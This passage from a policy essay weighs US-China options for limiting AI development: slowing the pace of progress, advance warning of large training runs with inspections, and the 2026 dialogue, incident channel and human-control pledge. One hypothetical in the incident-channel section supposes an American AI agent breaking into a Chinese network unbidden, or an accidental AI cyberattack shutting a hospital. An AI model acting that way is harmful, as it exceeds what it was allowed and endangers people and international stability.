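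Much therefore depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. If the old limit stays in force, a country that benefits from it can keep it there by prolonging the talks. Negotiators could reverse this advantage by making the limit fall automatically unless both sides voted to keep it. The more cautious country would then benefit from delay, although its rival might leave the agreement.

### Slowing the pace

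A limit on pace avoids the need to choose a final level. According to mtslive's *America First*, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 drew attention to the idea of slowing AI progress so that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, can catch up. In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

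The Center for American Progress similarly argues that keeping AI under control requires time more than chips, energy or money, and that the United States and China could work together to create more of it. This is a good reason to slow down if researchers can use the extra months productively, but it does not determine how much of a slowdown would be enough.

To set such a limit, governments would have to decide what to slow. They could restrict the growth of training compute, but models would keep improving through better methods. They could instead restrict gains in measured capability, which is closer to what worries them but requires very accurate tests. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, so in six months it would rise by 7 points at the current pace and 3.5 at half that pace. If each score could be off by up to 2 points either way, a real gain of 3.5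 points could be measured as anything from -0.5 to 7.5, and inspectors could mistake a country that was obeying the limit for one that had not slowed down.

Another approach is to control the activities that produce progress. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. It argues that unapproved training runs would then be extremely difficult to hide, and that governments could therefore enforce many kinds of slowdown, including measures to prevent an intelligence explosion. Inspectors could delay a large run or stop a fleet of automated researchers without a precise measure of capability. But they would need access to much of what companies and governments most want to hide, and they would have to find any undeclared laboratories.

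### Why equal slowing preserves a lead

Suppose the United States is 8 points ahead of China on Epoch AI's index, roughly the recent gap, and both countries normally gain 14 points a year. The table compares a year in which both halve their pace with a year in which only the United States does.

| Rule | US gain in a year | Chinese gain in a year | Gap after a year | Months the US needs to gain that much |
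|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 14 points | 14 points | 8 points | 7 |
| Both slow by half | 7 points | 7 points | 8 points | 14 |
| Only the US slows by half | 7 points | 14 points | 1 point | 2 |

If the United States and China slow equally, the gap stays at 8 points, but at the new pace those points represent 14 months of progress instead of 7, so China ends up further behind in time. This supports the Chinese complaint that a slowdown mostly suits whoever is already ahead, and Goldstein and Salib's view that China will not accept terms that keep it in second place.

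A shared ceiling that started at the current American level and rose slowly, by 7 points a year, would restrict the United States immediately and China only once it had caught up, after about 14 months. This would be fairer to China, but the United States would have to agree to lose its lead. Amodei instead wants to combine slower progress with tighter export controls, which would tend to preserve that lead.

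The United States could also slow down alone. mtslive points out that the case for coordinating with China depends on the possibility that China would otherwise overtake the United States, and asks whether this is realistic if only one country can produce a frontier model. The last row of the table assumes that Chinese progress continues at full speed. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, as ChinaTalk argues, their progress would slow too, and the result would be closer to the middle row. How much the United States would lose by slowing alone therefore depends largely on how much China could do without American models to learn from, which nobody has tested.

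A week before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the United States and China were not ready to slow down but still had plenty to discuss.

### Warning without a cap

In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) examines an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. The agreement would not restrict AI development, and a run could be any size as long as its developer declared it and accepted monitoring.

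National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly governed technical body would compare reports based on these records with inventories of chips. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious violation and what the consequences would be.

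As with the thresholds already in law, the exact number matters less here than in a ban. Lowering the threshold later would also be easier to accept, because developers would lose some secrecy but could still train the same models.

Suppose the agreement required 60 days' warning before a run of 10^26 FLOP on the 100,000 chips in the breakout example. A rival would know about the run 89 days before it ended, instead of 29 days if it noticed only when training began. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 77 days, so the extra notice could give the rival enough time to make a similar judgement before the run ended.

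Better information could also reduce the need for worst-case planning. In the earlier planning example, two countries each needed 0.8 extra units of AI for every unit the other had and added a 25 percent margin, so no amount was enough. If monitoring let them cut the margin to 10 percent, their requirements would settle at about 830 units.

Daley thinks such a bargain is most plausible if neither country expects a small, temporary lead to become permanent. Each then has more to gain from avoiding surprise than from hiding its work. If a large enough lead could be decisive, the country behind might welcome monitoring, but the country ahead would have no incentive to accept it. Daley assumes, without claiming to show, that the two governments have enough shared interest for a deal.

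### What monitoring would reveal

Dropping the cap does not make verification much easier, because inspectors still have to find undeclared runs. They might examine how many chips a country has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data they exchange. A rival could use the same information to learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did national security work. Even a series of compliance reports could show how often a laboratory ran experiments. A rival planning sabotage could also use the declared start of a run to time its attack.

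A government that hands over data today also has to consider what a rival might extract from it with future AI. Daley expects this to create a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. More powerful analysis makes cheating easier to detect but also makes every inspection more revealing.

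He compares this with the talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each government's number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, and did not come directly from the science. The treaty they signed later that year banned nuclear tests except those underground.

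Daley proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have shown ways to reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that these would work across a whole agreement against a determined state. Daley also wants both countries to start testing possible systems before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades developing the verification methods for the later, comprehensive test ban, and he thinks AI would need much shorter, revisable cycles.

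The vicious circle is a serious problem, but it need not prevent every agreement. Governments could begin with information that satellites and power meters already reveal, and demand closer access only after testing what that access would expose. A warning agreement can also survive some failures that would ruin a ban. An undetected run could give one side a capability that a ban forbids. A warning agreement would allow that capability, so the other side would lose only the notice it was due.

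### The September 2026 agreement

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to something much weaker than Daley's proposal. After President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November.

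Lonergan (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that these arrangements do not restrain either country's AI and have no means of enforcement or verification. She therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to reduce secrecy and avoid accidental war. The arrangements do not require the two governments to agree on how much AI is enough or who should be ahead.

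Her main precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent misunderstandings. In 1987 the two countries added centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended these to cyber crises. President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference. But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

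These cases show that rivals can communicate usefully without limiting their weapons, but not that communication slows an arms race. The 1963 hotline did not stop either superpower from expanding its missile force, and an AI channel would also leave both countries free to build more powerful models.

The channel could still help after an accident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. In VOA's account of the plans, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents before agreeing on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Even a warning system needs a threshold,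 but it is much easier to tell when a threshold for harm has been crossed than one for capability.

### Chinese suspicion of limits

Distrust and differing priorities help explain why the two governments have got no further than talking. Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to four people who attended.

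These accounts are mostly American, and each side suspects the other. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, doubts that Chinese leaders are as uninterested in the most powerful AI as they say. The newspaper also describes a concern that China might emphasise how far behind it is to win concessions. But Beijing has reason to be suspicious, since the United States openly wants to keep its lead and has used chip restrictions to do so.

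Later in 2024 the two countries did agree to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment left both free to improve their AI and did not favour the leader. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September 2026 results may be close to the most the relationship allows, partly because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

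### What happened in November

Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

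They met on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He also said this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

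Trump went further that day and announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The only specific commitment was therefore the one on human involvement, which restricts how armed forces use AI, not how much they have. Both countries can accept it without giving up a lead or a chance to catch up, but neither can check from outside whether a person made the other's decision.
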